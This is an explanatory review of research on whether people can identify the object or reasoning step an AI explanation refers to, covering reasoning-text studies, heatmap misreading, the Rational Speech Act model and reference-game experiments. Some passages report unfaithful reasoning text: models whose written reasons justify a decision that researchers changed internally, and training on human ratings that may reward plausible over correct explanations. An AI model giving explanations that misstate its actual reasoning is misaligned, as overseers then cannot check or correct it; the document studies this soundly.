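# How well people can tell which object or reasoning step an AI explanation refers to

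## What counts as identifying what a model means

An AI explanation is anything that helps a person see why a system produced its output, such as a sentence, a coloured picture or a page of working. Most explanations refer to something specific, such as an object in a photograph, a word in the input or a step in a calculation, and readers often misidentify it. Researchers measure this by showing people an explanation and a few candidates, and counting how often they pick the right one. The results matter most for overseers, the people who read a system's output or explanation in order to check or direct the system.

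Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ask a question of this kind in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. A language model had to work out how many metres James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. Before answering, it wrote reasoning text (also known as chain of thought), the step-by-step text that many current models produce before an answer. The reader sees the problem and the first seven sentences of this text, the seventh being "Each sprint is 60 meters." Four of the earlier sentences are labelled A to D, and the reader must say which of them, if removed, would have made the model write a different seventh sentence. A says that James is doing sprints, B restates the problem, including the 60 metres, C reads "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and D proposes to understand the components first.

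The right answer is C, though B is tempting because it contains the number. When C was removed, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find", an opening the reader is given as a hint. When B was removed, the model still wrote a sentence with the same meaning as before, presumably because it could get the number from the problem itself.

The question has five parts. The explanation is the reasoning text. The target is what the reader should find, here sentence C, and the distractors are the wrong options, A, B and D. The fourth part is the reader, and the fifth is whatever makes C the right answer, here an experiment on the model. Identification accuracy is the share of trials in which readers pick the target, and changing any of the five parts can change the accuracy.

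### Where the right answer comes from

The simplest source for the correct answer is the experimenter's own choice of object. In *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested models that take in images and text and reply in text. They drew a box around one object in a photograph and asked a model to describe it so that another person could tell it from everything else in view. They then gave a reader the description and the photograph without the box. The reader could click on the object, answer that it was nowhere to be found, or answer that several things fitted the description. A click inside the object's outline counted as correct. For one photograph of a parade, a person wrote "The fire truck farthest from the camera." A model instructed to be brief wrote "Red fire truck", which identifies the truck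 only if no other red fire truck is in view.

In a reference game, a speaker describes one item among several and a listener must pick it out. The phrase meant to single out the item is called a referring expression. The experimenter chooses the target before the model writes its description, so there is no dispute about what the target was.

An experimenter can also set the target by planting an error. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) took correct solutions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and put one mistake into some of them, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. They checked by hand that each altered solution contained exactly one intended error, then had 50 participants look for it. They planted errors because the ones models make by themselves are hard to control across different formats.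 Planting an error makes its location certain, but a mistake designed to be findable may be easier to spot than one a model makes unprompted.

The sprint question uses a third source, a cause measured by intervening on the model. Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence counted as a cause. This kind of answer is the hardest to define because it depends on the intervention. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) instead slightly changes the numbers in a step and measures the effect on the model's final answer. Steps with hardly any effect count as "decorative". A sentence could easily change the next sentence without affecting the final answer, so a reader's reply might be correct under only one of the procedures.

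The explanations also differ in purpose. A description of a fire truck is meant to help somebody find the fire truck. The Rational Speech Act model, a set of equations in which speakers and listeners reason about each other, fits that situation well. In tests where people look for the important sentence or the error in a model's reasoning, the text was not written to help them find it. A sentence like "let me break this down step by step" was not meant to signal its own importance, and models do not insert errors for readers to notice, so the reader is more like an investigator than a listener.

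### Correcting for guesses

A reader who understands nothing will still hit the target now and then: half the time with two options, a quarter of the time with four. The usual correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

where chance is the accuracy of pure guessing. Guessing scores 0, a perfect reader scores 1, and a reader who does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

Suppose readers pick the target 60% of the time from two options. Their corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.20. Readers who pick it 60% of the time from four options score (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.47. If readers either know the answer or guess blindly on each trial, the first group knew it on 20% of trials and the second on about 47%. The two-option group would have to pick the target about 73% of the time to match the four-option group's corrected score.

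*MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on film, art, theatre and games, uses this formula for its single-answer questions because the number of options varies. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand industrial machines, makes the same adjustment on the grounds that a score of 0.5 is not evidence of skill when random guessing would score the same.

Correcting for guessing can make a result look much weaker. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed people four possible predictions from an image classifier, each with its own explanation, and asked which prediction was correct. Some of the explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image or text that counted most towards an output. (Concept-based explanations, also common, list properties that a person would recognise, such as a striped wing, and show how much each one counted.) People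 chose correctly about 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The corrected score is 0.20, the same as for people who choose correctly 60% of the time between two options.

The formula assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, which is often false. If every reader can rule out two of four options without the explanation, guessing between the other two yields 50% accuracy, and 60% accuracy again gives a score of 0.20. A related problem is that people may recognise the object in the picture and ignore the explanation. To reduce this risk, Kim and colleagues used bird species that non-experts struggle to tell apart and left out the names of the predicted classes.

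Distractors can also lower accuracy. Levy and colleagues picked theirs at random from the sentences that had no influence, yet sentence B is about as good a decoy as one could design.

Click tests such as the one with the fire truck have no fixed number of options, so they have no single guessing rate. A random click is more likely to land on a large object than a small one. However, these tests let readers say they are unsure, whereas a reader who is unsure in a forced-choice test has to guess and may be right by chance.

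### Misread explanations and unfaithful ones

Identification is related to two older ideas. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Neither measures whether a reader correctly identifies the object or reasoning step that the explanation refers to.

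People can misread a heatmap over a film review even if it is perfectly faithful, meaning that its colours record exactly how much each word moved the model's verdict. Such a heatmap is about as explicit as an explanation gets. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports studies in which crowdworkers looked at coloured text of this sort and rated how important each word was. Their ratings shifted with the length of the word, the length of the sentence, and how many such displays they had already seen. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) adds that the importance shown for other words can change how laypeople read the importance of a given word. That result comes from one setting, English Wikipedia text with English-speaking crowdworkers, and establishes only that the effect exists.

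In the opposite case, people read an explanation correctly, but the explanation is wrong about the model. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to call a tool, such as a web search. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could predict the decision, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning text. The researchers then shifted the internal activity along the direction that represented the decision. The model's behaviour flipped in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and when it did, the reasoning text often gave reasons for the new choice. If the text said the model called the search tool because it needed a recent figure, and a reader reported that reason, a test that used the stated reason as the right answer would mark the reader correct, even though the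 researchers' intervention had changed the decision.

We might expect cases like this because training on people's ratings of a model's answers may reward plausible explanations over correct ones (*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, 2024).

What such a test measures depends on which answers it counts as correct. If the right answer is whatever people think the model ought to have relied on, the test measures something close to plausibility. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers commonly use agreement with human highlights to measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who could judge it would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Some researchers test the model itself instead, for instance by erasing the words that a heatmap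 marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this method but don't endorse its assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They call for measuring how faithful an explanation is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Faithfulness still has no settled measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every available test is a proxy, and Sun found that training a model to do better on one such test does not reliably improve its results on others.

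When the right answer is a measured cause, as in the sprint question, a reader succeeds only if the text indicates the cause and the reader notices it. Participants in that study chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and we can't tell from that figure alone which condition failed. One way to find out is to also test people on explanations that ought to work. Ma and colleagues did this by including descriptions written by people alongside those from models. If readers can find the object from a person's description but not from the model's, the problem is in the model's description.

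### Who needs this, and who sits the tests

Explanations can help people make better decisions even when people misunderstand what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight meaningful words and would make better decisions as a result, though every heatmap pointed at something the model had ignored. Jessica Hullman comes close to saying that only better decisions matter in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, which argues that explanations are a means to an end and that researchers should say which decision an explanation is supposed to improve. On this view, whether people understand an explanation is an "upstream" matter, and it seems right that a good score on understanding doesn't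 guarantee better decisions.

Such a system might be enough for an overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer, but it would be useless to one who wants to repair the model. Correcting a chain of reasoning requires knowing which step is wrong, and tracing a failure requires identifying its cause. Approving an action also depends on knowing what the model means. An overseer who lets an AI agent delete "the old backup" needs to know which backup the agent is referring to.

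Hardly any of the people who take these tests are overseers in this sense. Kim and colleagues say most human studies in their field use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and they simplified their explanations for people with little knowledge of machine learning. Levy and colleagues recruited 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a similar service, and paid them about £11 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. None of them had to live with the consequences of a wrong answer or had spent months getting to know the model.

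Professionals might do better, though Jacovi and Goldberg point to evidence that even experts put too much faith in explanations. Most papers in the field test no readers at all. Of the 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability that Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, only 128 (0.7%) reported a study with people. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, which tested crowdworkers, recommends that anyone planning to rely on a heatmap repeat the test with the heatmap's intended audience and task.

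## How a rational listener infers the intended object

A description can fit several objects and still lead a listener to the right one, because the listener can consider what else the speaker might have said. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of this in 1975. He argued that people in conversation cooperate and expect each other to give enough information (the maxim of Quantity), tell the truth (Quality), stay relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). *Hey, guess what* (2026) illustrates Quantity with the word "warm". Hot soup is also warm, but a cooperative speaker who knew the soup was hot would have said so, so a listener who is told it's warm concludes that it isn't hot. If a speaker gives surprisingly little information, the listener may also conclude that the speaker knows no more.

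### The three equations

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model turns this reasoning into arithmetic. Its standard form, as set out by Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, starts with a literal listener, L0, who uses only what the words mean and what was likely beforehand:

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × T(u, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world (in a reference game, the object the speaker means) and u is the utterance. L0(s | u) is the probability the literal listener gives to s after hearing u. The prior P(s) is the probability of s before anyone speaks, and T(u, s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to 1, we calculate the right-hand side for every s and divide each result by the total.

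Next comes a speaker, S1, who knows which s she means and chooses her words by imagining how L0 would take them:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the cost of the utterance, such as the effort of producing a long phrase. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best utterance. As α approaches 0, she picks at random among the true utterances, and as it grows, she settles on the best one. When C(u) is the same for every utterance, the right-hand side amounts to L0(s | u) raised to the power α. The speaker never says anything false, because the literal listener would then have zero probability of choosing s.

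The pragmatic listener, L1, then works backwards from the speaker:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

This is Bayes' rule. The listener weighs each possibility by how likely it was beforehand and how likely the speaker was to say u if she meant it.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's equation splits into factors for truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. This basic version has no separate term for Relation.

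*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects that the literal listener has no clear place in Grice's scheme, and that S1 is a naive speaker because she plans for somebody who attends only to literal meaning. That seems a fair reading of Grice. But a calculation in which two people reason about each other needs a starting point, and the literal listener can serve as one even if nobody listens that way.

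### Three objects and four words

Suppose a speaker and a listener are looking at a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker may say one of the words "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". All four words take the same effort to say, and each object is equally likely to be the target.

"Blue" is true of two objects, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 0.5. The same goes for "square". "Green" and "circle" are each true of only one object, so the listener gives that object a probability of 1.

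A speaker with α = 1 who means the blue circle can truthfully say "blue" or "circle". The literal listener would pick the right object with probability 0.5 after hearing "blue" and 1 after hearing "circle". The speaker chooses each word in proportion to these probabilities, which sum to 1.5, so she says "blue" with probability 1/3 and "circle" with probability 2/3. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" each give the listener a 0.5 probability of picking it, so she is equally likely to say either. The same steps for the green square complete the table.

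| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the entries in the "blue" column, which are 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle. Dividing each by their sum, 5/6, gives probabilities of 0.6 for the square and 0.4 for the circle. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

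At α = 4, the speaker more strongly prefers the more informative word. For the blue circle, "blue" now scores 0.5 to the fourth power, or 1/16, against 1 for "circle", so she says "blue" with probability 1/17. For the blue square, the two words still tie, so she says each with probability 0.5. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore assigns the blue square a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1/17), or about 0.89.

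To convert these probabilities into identification accuracy, we assume that each object is the target equally often and that listeners always pick the most likely object, guessing when there is a tie. At α = 1, the literal listener finds the target 72% of the time and the pragmatic listener 78%, compared with 33% for random guessing. At α = 4, the figures are 81% and 96%. Reasoning about the speaker therefore helps more when α is higher, meaning the speaker chooses her words more carefully.

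The listener's prior can reverse the inference. At α = 1, "blue" favours the square by only 3 to 2, so a pragmatic listener who already thought the blue circle twice as likely as the blue square would still choose the circle, with a probability of 0.57 against 0.43. At α = 4, the word favours the square by 8.5 to 1, and the same listener would choose the square. Both calculations keep the literal listener's prior equal across objects, as the standard version does.

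Word cost can remove the inference. If the cost of "circle" is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than that of the other words, a speaker who means the blue circle is equally likely to say "blue" or "circle", whatever the value of α. A listener who hears "blue" then assigns each of the two blue objects a probability of 0.5.

### How well the model predicts people's bets

The three-object game comes from *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012), which tested the model with α = 1 and equal costs. Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw three objects that differed on two of three features (colour, shape and texture) and bet 100 points, divided among the options. The arrangements fell into seven types, depending on how many objects shared the target's features.

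One group of 206 people saw a marked object and bet on which word a speaker would use for it. A second group of 263 learned that a speaker had used a word such as "blue" and bet on which object she meant. The remaining 276 bet on the object knowing only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Their bets measured the prior, since some objects stand out before anyone describes them.

The model's predictions correlated with the average bets of the first group at r = 0.98 and with those of the second at r = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit. The prior alone did not account for the listeners' bets, which correlated with the third group's bets at only r = 0.19.

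The 0.99 correlation somewhat overstates how well the model captures pragmatic inference. Many of the model's predictions are 0 or 100, because a word is false of an object or fits only one, and a literal listener would make the same predictions there. Without those cases the correlation was 0.87, which is still high. The 0.99 is also a correlation between averages, and *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (Mayn and Demberg, 2026) notes that individuals vary widely in how readily they draw such inferences. Finally, the correlation doesn't measure how often listeners identify the right object. If listeners split their bets 60 to 40, exactly as the model predicts, they still put 40% of their points on the less likely object.

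### What the listener has to know

The inference from "blue" to the blue square depends on several conditions that the experimenters arranged. One is that the speaker and listener share a vocabulary. If the speaker counts turquoise as blue and the listener doesn't, they disagree about which objects the word fits before any reasoning starts.

The listener must also know what else the speaker could have said. *Reasoning in Reference Games* describes both the objects and the available messages as common ground between the players. A mistake about the messages can reverse the inference. Suppose the speaker cannot say "circle". She then always calls the blue circle "blue", but she still calls the blue square "blue" only half the time. A listener who knows this and hears "blue" gives the circle a probability of 2/3. A listener who assumes that "circle" was available picks the square and is wrong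 two-thirds of the time.

One must also know the prior, which Frank and Goodman needed a separate group of people to measure. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) argues more generally that the expectations Grice described themselves produce misunderstandings when two people reason from different background assumptions.

Finally, the speaker must have chosen her words to inform this listener. If she picked any true word at random, "blue" would not help the listener tell which blue object she meant. Researchers can try to train an AI system to choose words as the equations assume, but the reader of an ordinary AI explanation seldom knows what else the system might have written, or whether it was choosing its words for a reader.

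### From objects to causes

An explanation usually names one cause and leaves out others that are equally real. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, apply the RSA steps to sentences of the form "E because C". Each possible state is now a causal situation, which specifies what happened and what depended on what. The sentence is literally true if C was an actual cause of E, roughly a factor that helped bring E about.

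Even a literal listener learns more from an explanation than its words state. Suppose Alice gets a tan if she visits a tanning salon, or if she is in Rome and it is sunny there. She tells Bob that she is tanned because she was in Rome. Being in Rome could only have caused the tan if it was sunny, so Bob also learns that it was sunny there.

A pragmatic listener can learn from the causes a speaker omits. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether the birthday is another. Alice tells him, "Because you were late." If Bob interprets her literally, he learns nothing, since her answer is true whether or not the birthday mattered. If he interprets her pragmatically, he concludes that it didn't matter, because Alice would otherwise have mentioned it, much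 as the speaker in the object game would have said "circle".

Harding and colleagues also change the speaker's goal. She now chooses the utterance that maximizes the reward from the listener's action, minus a penalty for the utterance itself. This makes relevance matter, which it didn't in the basic model. Suppose a thatched house burned down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the dry weather. Naming either cause rules out one wrong theory, so both are equally informative. But if Bob is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof, hearing about the thatch is more useful. An explanation's goodness is the listener's expected reward after hearing it minus his expected reward without it, so a harmful explanation has a negative score.

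Unlike the speaker in the object game, a speaker who cares only about the listener's reward might name a false cause if it led the listener to the right decision. Her explanation would then score well because it helped the listener decide, like the heatmaps Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which improved users' decisions but highlighted words the model had ignored.

Harding and colleagues offer a theory with no new experiment, but earlier studies had tested parts of it. One of these, *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022), studied listeners. When an outcome needs two causes, people tend to name the more unusual one, but when either would have been enough, they tend to name the more usual one. Suppose Suzy had to pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school, and was likely to fail one of them. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, we infer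 that anatomy was the one she was likely to fail.

Mechanical Turk workers watched animated scenes of either billiard balls passing through barriers or two employees setting off a motion detector. They chose explanations themselves, then read one from a fictional observer called Ben and judged which scene he had seen. In the first experiment, 154 people knew whether the outcome needed both causes and had to infer whether Ben had named the unusual one. On a scale where 100 meant they were certain he had, they averaged 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was enough.

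In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was unusual and had to infer whether both were necessary. On a scale where 100 meant certainly both, they averaged 74 if Ben named the unusual cause and 27 if he named the usual one. The participants themselves had named the unusual cause 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two structures are equally likely beforehand and Ben names the unusual cause, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73, that both were necessary, which is close to the participants' average of 74.

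People seem to have used themselves as a model of the speaker. Those whose own choice of cause changed with the causal structure drew inferences about twice as strong as those who always named the same kind of cause. Using oneself as a model works if the speaker shares the listener's habits, which an AI system may not. We also cannot tell from the experiments whether people were right, because the researchers assigned Ben's explanations and he had not actually seen any scene. The participants were also a careful group, since the researchers excluded 27% of recruits from the first experiment and 33% from the second for failing checks.

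### Choosing what to explain

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) tested which explanations speakers choose. They had 590 people on Prolific play a game with two switches, a blue one that came on 80% of the time and an orange one that came on 20% of the time. The twelve conditions varied whether the team won or lost a point, whether this required both switches to come on or at least one, and in which of three ways a teammate would later be able to influence one switch. The teammate didn't know the probabilities. After a round in which both switches had come on, she asked why the team had won or lost the point. Participants could name blue, name orange, or answer that both explanations were equally good.

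Suppose both switches must be on to win, and the teammate can turn one on for certain. Choosing orange gives an 80% chance of winning, because blue will probably come on by itself, while choosing blue gives only 20%. Naming orange is therefore more useful to the teammate, even though both switches caused the win. The predictions of a model that combined usefulness with accuracy correlated with people's choices at r = 0.81, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. Part of that advantage may come from the combined model's extra adjustable weight, which the researchers fitted to the same choices. Still, people were more likely to call the options equal when explaining than when choosing a switch themselves, as we would expect if they also cared about accuracy. A listener who takes "because the orange switch turned on" as a claim about the main cause would misunderstand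 a speaker who named orange because it was useful.

A speaker also has to work out what the listener is missing. In the model from *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024), Alice leads Bob to a shop by an odd route, and Bob asks why they are going that way. She infers what he wrongly believes from his question and from the earlier turns he didn't question. She then picks the true statements that will best reduce his surprise, now and later in the walk. She prefers to keep explanations short and to avoid telling Bob what he already knows, which may seem condescending.

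The researchers asked 100 people on Prolific to build Alice's explanation from four possible statements, in scenarios drawn from a set of 15. The full model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people chose each statement (r² = 0.88). Removing the penalty for redundant statements reduced r² to 0.51. Removing Alice's inference about Bob's beliefs, the central part of the theory, reduced it only to 0.86, though that inference did explain people's preferences in particular scenarios. The results are good evidence that people avoid telling others what they already know, but weaker evidence that they reconstruct the other person's beliefs in detail. The model also leaves out limits on Bob's reasoning. For example, a chess novice may know the rules but not see why an expert gave up her queen. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) later applied a similar approach to tactful and candid explanations.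 In a replication, r² was 0.76 for tactful explanations and 0.90 for candid ones.

### Judging an explanation by what the listener does

Unlike the experiments on causes, *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations helped anybody, using directions to a hidden treasure. Fifty people saw complete maps of 24 grid-like dungeons and wrote messages for a partner who could see only the area nearby. They wrote 1,200 explanations, averaging 21 words each.

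To score each explanation, a language model (DeepSeek-R1) translated it into a rough program specifying which moves to make and which areas to head for. A simulated agent with the same limited view then followed the program. An explanation scored well if the agent reached the treasure reliably, took a short path and rarely needed a new translation. The equation for how a speaker chooses among explanations has the same form as S1, but uses this score in place of the listener's probability of the right belief.

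The researchers selected a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map and tested them on new groups from Prolific. Fifty people rated how helpful the explanations were, 50 searched for the treasure without an explanation, and 150 searched with one. Ratings rose by about 18 points out of 100 with each increase in quality level. People who had an explanation took about 7.7 fewer steps than those without, and each increase in quality level shortened the path by about 3.7 steps. The benefit varied between maps. The score predicted ratings far better than the explanation's length did, so people weren't simply giving shorter explanations higher ratings.

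One of the bad messages was an instruction to go to the top right of the map as best the partner could. A good one listed moves between landmarks, such as going left as far as a wooden box. Landmarks help a listener who has gone wrong find the route again, while a bare count of steps gives them no way to notice a mistake.

The simulated agent was an imperfect substitute for human readers, however. It succeeded at least 70% of the time with 19 explanations that people rated below 70, and less than 70% of the time with 15 that people rated 70 or higher. The 15 that only people favoured were about twice as long as the 19 that worked only for the agent, and 60% of them contained exact step counts, compared with 16% of the 19. If the agent misread one step, it could go wrong for the rest of the route. The comparison uses people's ratings rather than their success at following the explanations,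 so we don't know whether people could have followed the longer ones. But an AI system trained to write explanations that this agent can follow would probably learn to write terse ones that people consider unhelpful.

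## Picking out an object from a model's description

In click tests, like the one with the fire truck, a person tries to find an object in a picture from a written description. People succeed about nine times in ten when another person wrote the description, and noticeably less often when a model did. The task ought to be easy with a model's description too, because it is meant to be understood and the person can see everything it refers to.

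### Trying out descriptions on a modelled listener

The RSA speaker in the three-object game could compare all four available words by calculating how a literal listener would interpret each one. A speaker that can use whole sentences has too many possibilities to compare them all. To avoid comparing every possible sentence, *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) used one model to propose captions and another to judge them. Both models were trained on ordinary captions of cartoon scenes. The first generated captions from a single scene, and the second estimated which of two scenes a caption fitted.

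For each pair of scenes, the captioner wrote 100 captions of the target, and the system kept the one with the highest score:

score = (captioner's probability of writing the caption)^λ × (listener model's probability of choosing the target)^(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.02, the listener model's probability almost entirely determined which description the system chose. One target scene showed an owl wearing a hat and sitting in a tree. Only the tree distinguished the scene from the distractor, and the system wrote that the owl was sitting in the tree.

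Mechanical Turk workers picked the right scene 81% of the time from these captions, compared with 64% from the captioner alone and 69% from an earlier method. Guessing would have given 50%. When the two scenes differed by a single object, accuracy fell to 68% with the system's captions and 53% with the captioner's. Most of the improvement came from having several captions to choose from. In development tests, accuracy was 66% when the captioner generated one caption, 83% when it generated 100, and 85% when it generated 1,000.

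The small weight on the captioner was a precaution. Andreas and Klein warned that a system optimising for an imperfect listener model might find sentences that get exactly the right response from that model but no longer resemble human language.

Later systems learned from listeners' choices instead of only consulting a listener while writing. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, placed a speaker and a listener at different points in a virtual room containing three balls. The speaker saw the target ball in blue, while the listener saw three red ones, often from a very different angle. Human listeners picked the right ball in 87.6% of scenes when the speaker was a person, 64.9% when it was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 55.7% when it was LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model with public weights. Guessing would succeed in 33%. The human speakers often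 located the ball relative to themselves or the listener ("on your left"), while the models mostly located it relative to other objects in the room. The models' approach helps less if the listener is facing the other way.

Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on 200 of its own descriptions, each with three guesses from human listeners. If a listener chose the wrong ball, the training treated the description as fitting that ball better than the target. People's success rate rose from 58.9% to 69.3%, slightly above GPT-4o's on the same scenes, and the average description shrank from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16. The gain was smaller when LLaVA-1.5 itself supplied the guesses. On a set of 195 scenes, the model trained that way reached 66.7%, compared with 69.2% for the one trained with human guesses.

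### Ambiguity, padding and missing locations

The fire truck example comes from a test by Ma and colleagues, who built a collection of 1,485 photographs called RefOI. About two-thirds of the photographs contain other objects of the same kind as the target. Human listeners found the target from 92% of people's spoken descriptions and 89% of their written ones. GPT-4o did best of the eight models, at 60% when told to describe the object so that somebody else could find it, and 52% when also told to be brief. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems, but the faults still matter because later work tries to train them away.

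Ambiguity reduced accuracy the most. When the target was the only object of its kind, people found it from GPT-4o's longer descriptions 83% of the time, but this dropped to 48% when there were others of the same kind. With descriptions spoken by people, the rate fell only from 94% to 92%. GPT-4o evidently recognised what the object was, but often didn't mention what distinguished it from the others.

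A second fault was that models used unnecessary words. Among descriptions that singled out the object, about 90% of the words in GPT-4o's longer descriptions and 53% in its brief ones didn't help identify it, compared with under 10% for people. Models also said less than people about where objects were. In simple pictures of two shapes, where "left", "lighter", "smaller" or "square" would each have been enough, people tended to use whichever difference was most obvious. The preferences of three LLaVA models changed much less than people's as the differences grew.

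People were more likely to report that several objects fitted when the description was brief. With GPT-4o, switching from longer to brief descriptions raised these reports from 24% to 32%, while wrong clicks barely changed, from 12% to 11%. With LLaVA-13B, reports of several matches rose from 26% to 57%, but wrong clicks fell from 26% to 10%. Longer descriptions produced more wrong clicks for all six general-purpose models, though they usually produced more right ones too. An overseer who notices that "the old backup" could mean two things can ask which one is meant, but she has no reason to ask if a long, specific description leads her to the wrong backup.

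### Rewarding the words that move a listener's eyes

In most training of this kind, the only feedback the speaker gets on a description is whether the listener found the object. This doesn't identify which words were responsible. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, tried to reward individual words by predicting where a listener would look while hearing them.

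Wright and Suhr first built a listener model, which takes a photograph and a description and predicts a gaze point for each word. They started with Molmo-7B, a 2024 model with public weights that can point at things in images, and trained it on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements as they looked at photographs and heard descriptions of objects in them. They allowed 0.2 seconds for each word to register, then paired it with the last place the person's eyes rested before the next word, though short words sometimes had no such place. On recordings it hadn't trained on, the model's predicted path ended on the target 84% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier gaze model. Every recording came from a listener who found the object, so the model had no examples of how people look around when a description confuses them.

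The speaker was another copy of Molmo-7B. In each round of training, it described a boxed object in a photograph, and the gaze listener predicted the path of a person's eyes from a random starting point outside the box. Each word then received a reward, and Wright and Suhr tried four formulas for calculating it. In these formulas, b is the box around the object, g₀ is the starting point, gₜ is the gaze point after word t, and d is the distance from a gaze point to the nearest part of the box.

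| Reward | Formula for word t |
|---|---|
| Last hit | 1 if the final gaze point is in b, otherwise 0 |
| Any hit | 1 if any gaze point is in b, otherwise 0 |
| First hit | 1 if the gaze reaches b and t is no later than the word that first brings it there, otherwise 0 (the end-of-description marker also gets 1 if the gaze reaches b) |
| Distance | (d(gₜ₋₁, b) − d(gₜ, b)) / d(g₀, b) |

The first two give every word in a description the same reward. The other two distinguish between words. Suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels from a bowl and the speaker says "white bowl bottom left". If the words bring the gaze to within 180, 120, 40 and finally 0 pixels, the distance rewards are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Because the intermediate distances cancel, the total for a whole description is always

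1 − d(g_T, b) / d(g₀, b)

where g_T is the final gaze point. The total can't exceed 1 however long the speaker goes on, and once the gaze is inside the box, further words earn nothing if it stays there and lose reward if it wanders off. The any-hit reward puts no such limit on length. Each additional word gives the gaze one more chance to land in the box.

Training made highly rewarded words more likely and penalised the speaker for drifting too far from the original Molmo. In a test with the first-hit reward but without that penalty, descriptions shrank to one or two tokens.

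For comparison, Wright and Suhr trained other speakers with an ordinary copy of Molmo as the listener, whose task was to point at the described object. In the simplest version, the listener read the whole description, and the only reward was for the listener pointing at the right place. In the other versions, it pointed after every word, so that three of the formulas above could apply to its guesses.

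### Length against success

Wright and Suhr tested the speakers on 800 objects, 200 from each of four test sets. Three Prolific workers heard each description from a speech synthesiser and clicked on the photograph. A description counted as successful if at least two of them clicked inside the target's box. The researchers excluded anyone who missed more than one of five human-written descriptions included as a check. The times below are measured from the start of the speech.

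| Speaker | Success (%) | Words | Seconds to find target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Molmo, no extra training | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze listener, any hit | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, last hit | 77.7 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| Gaze listener, distance | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Gaze listener, first hit | 73.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
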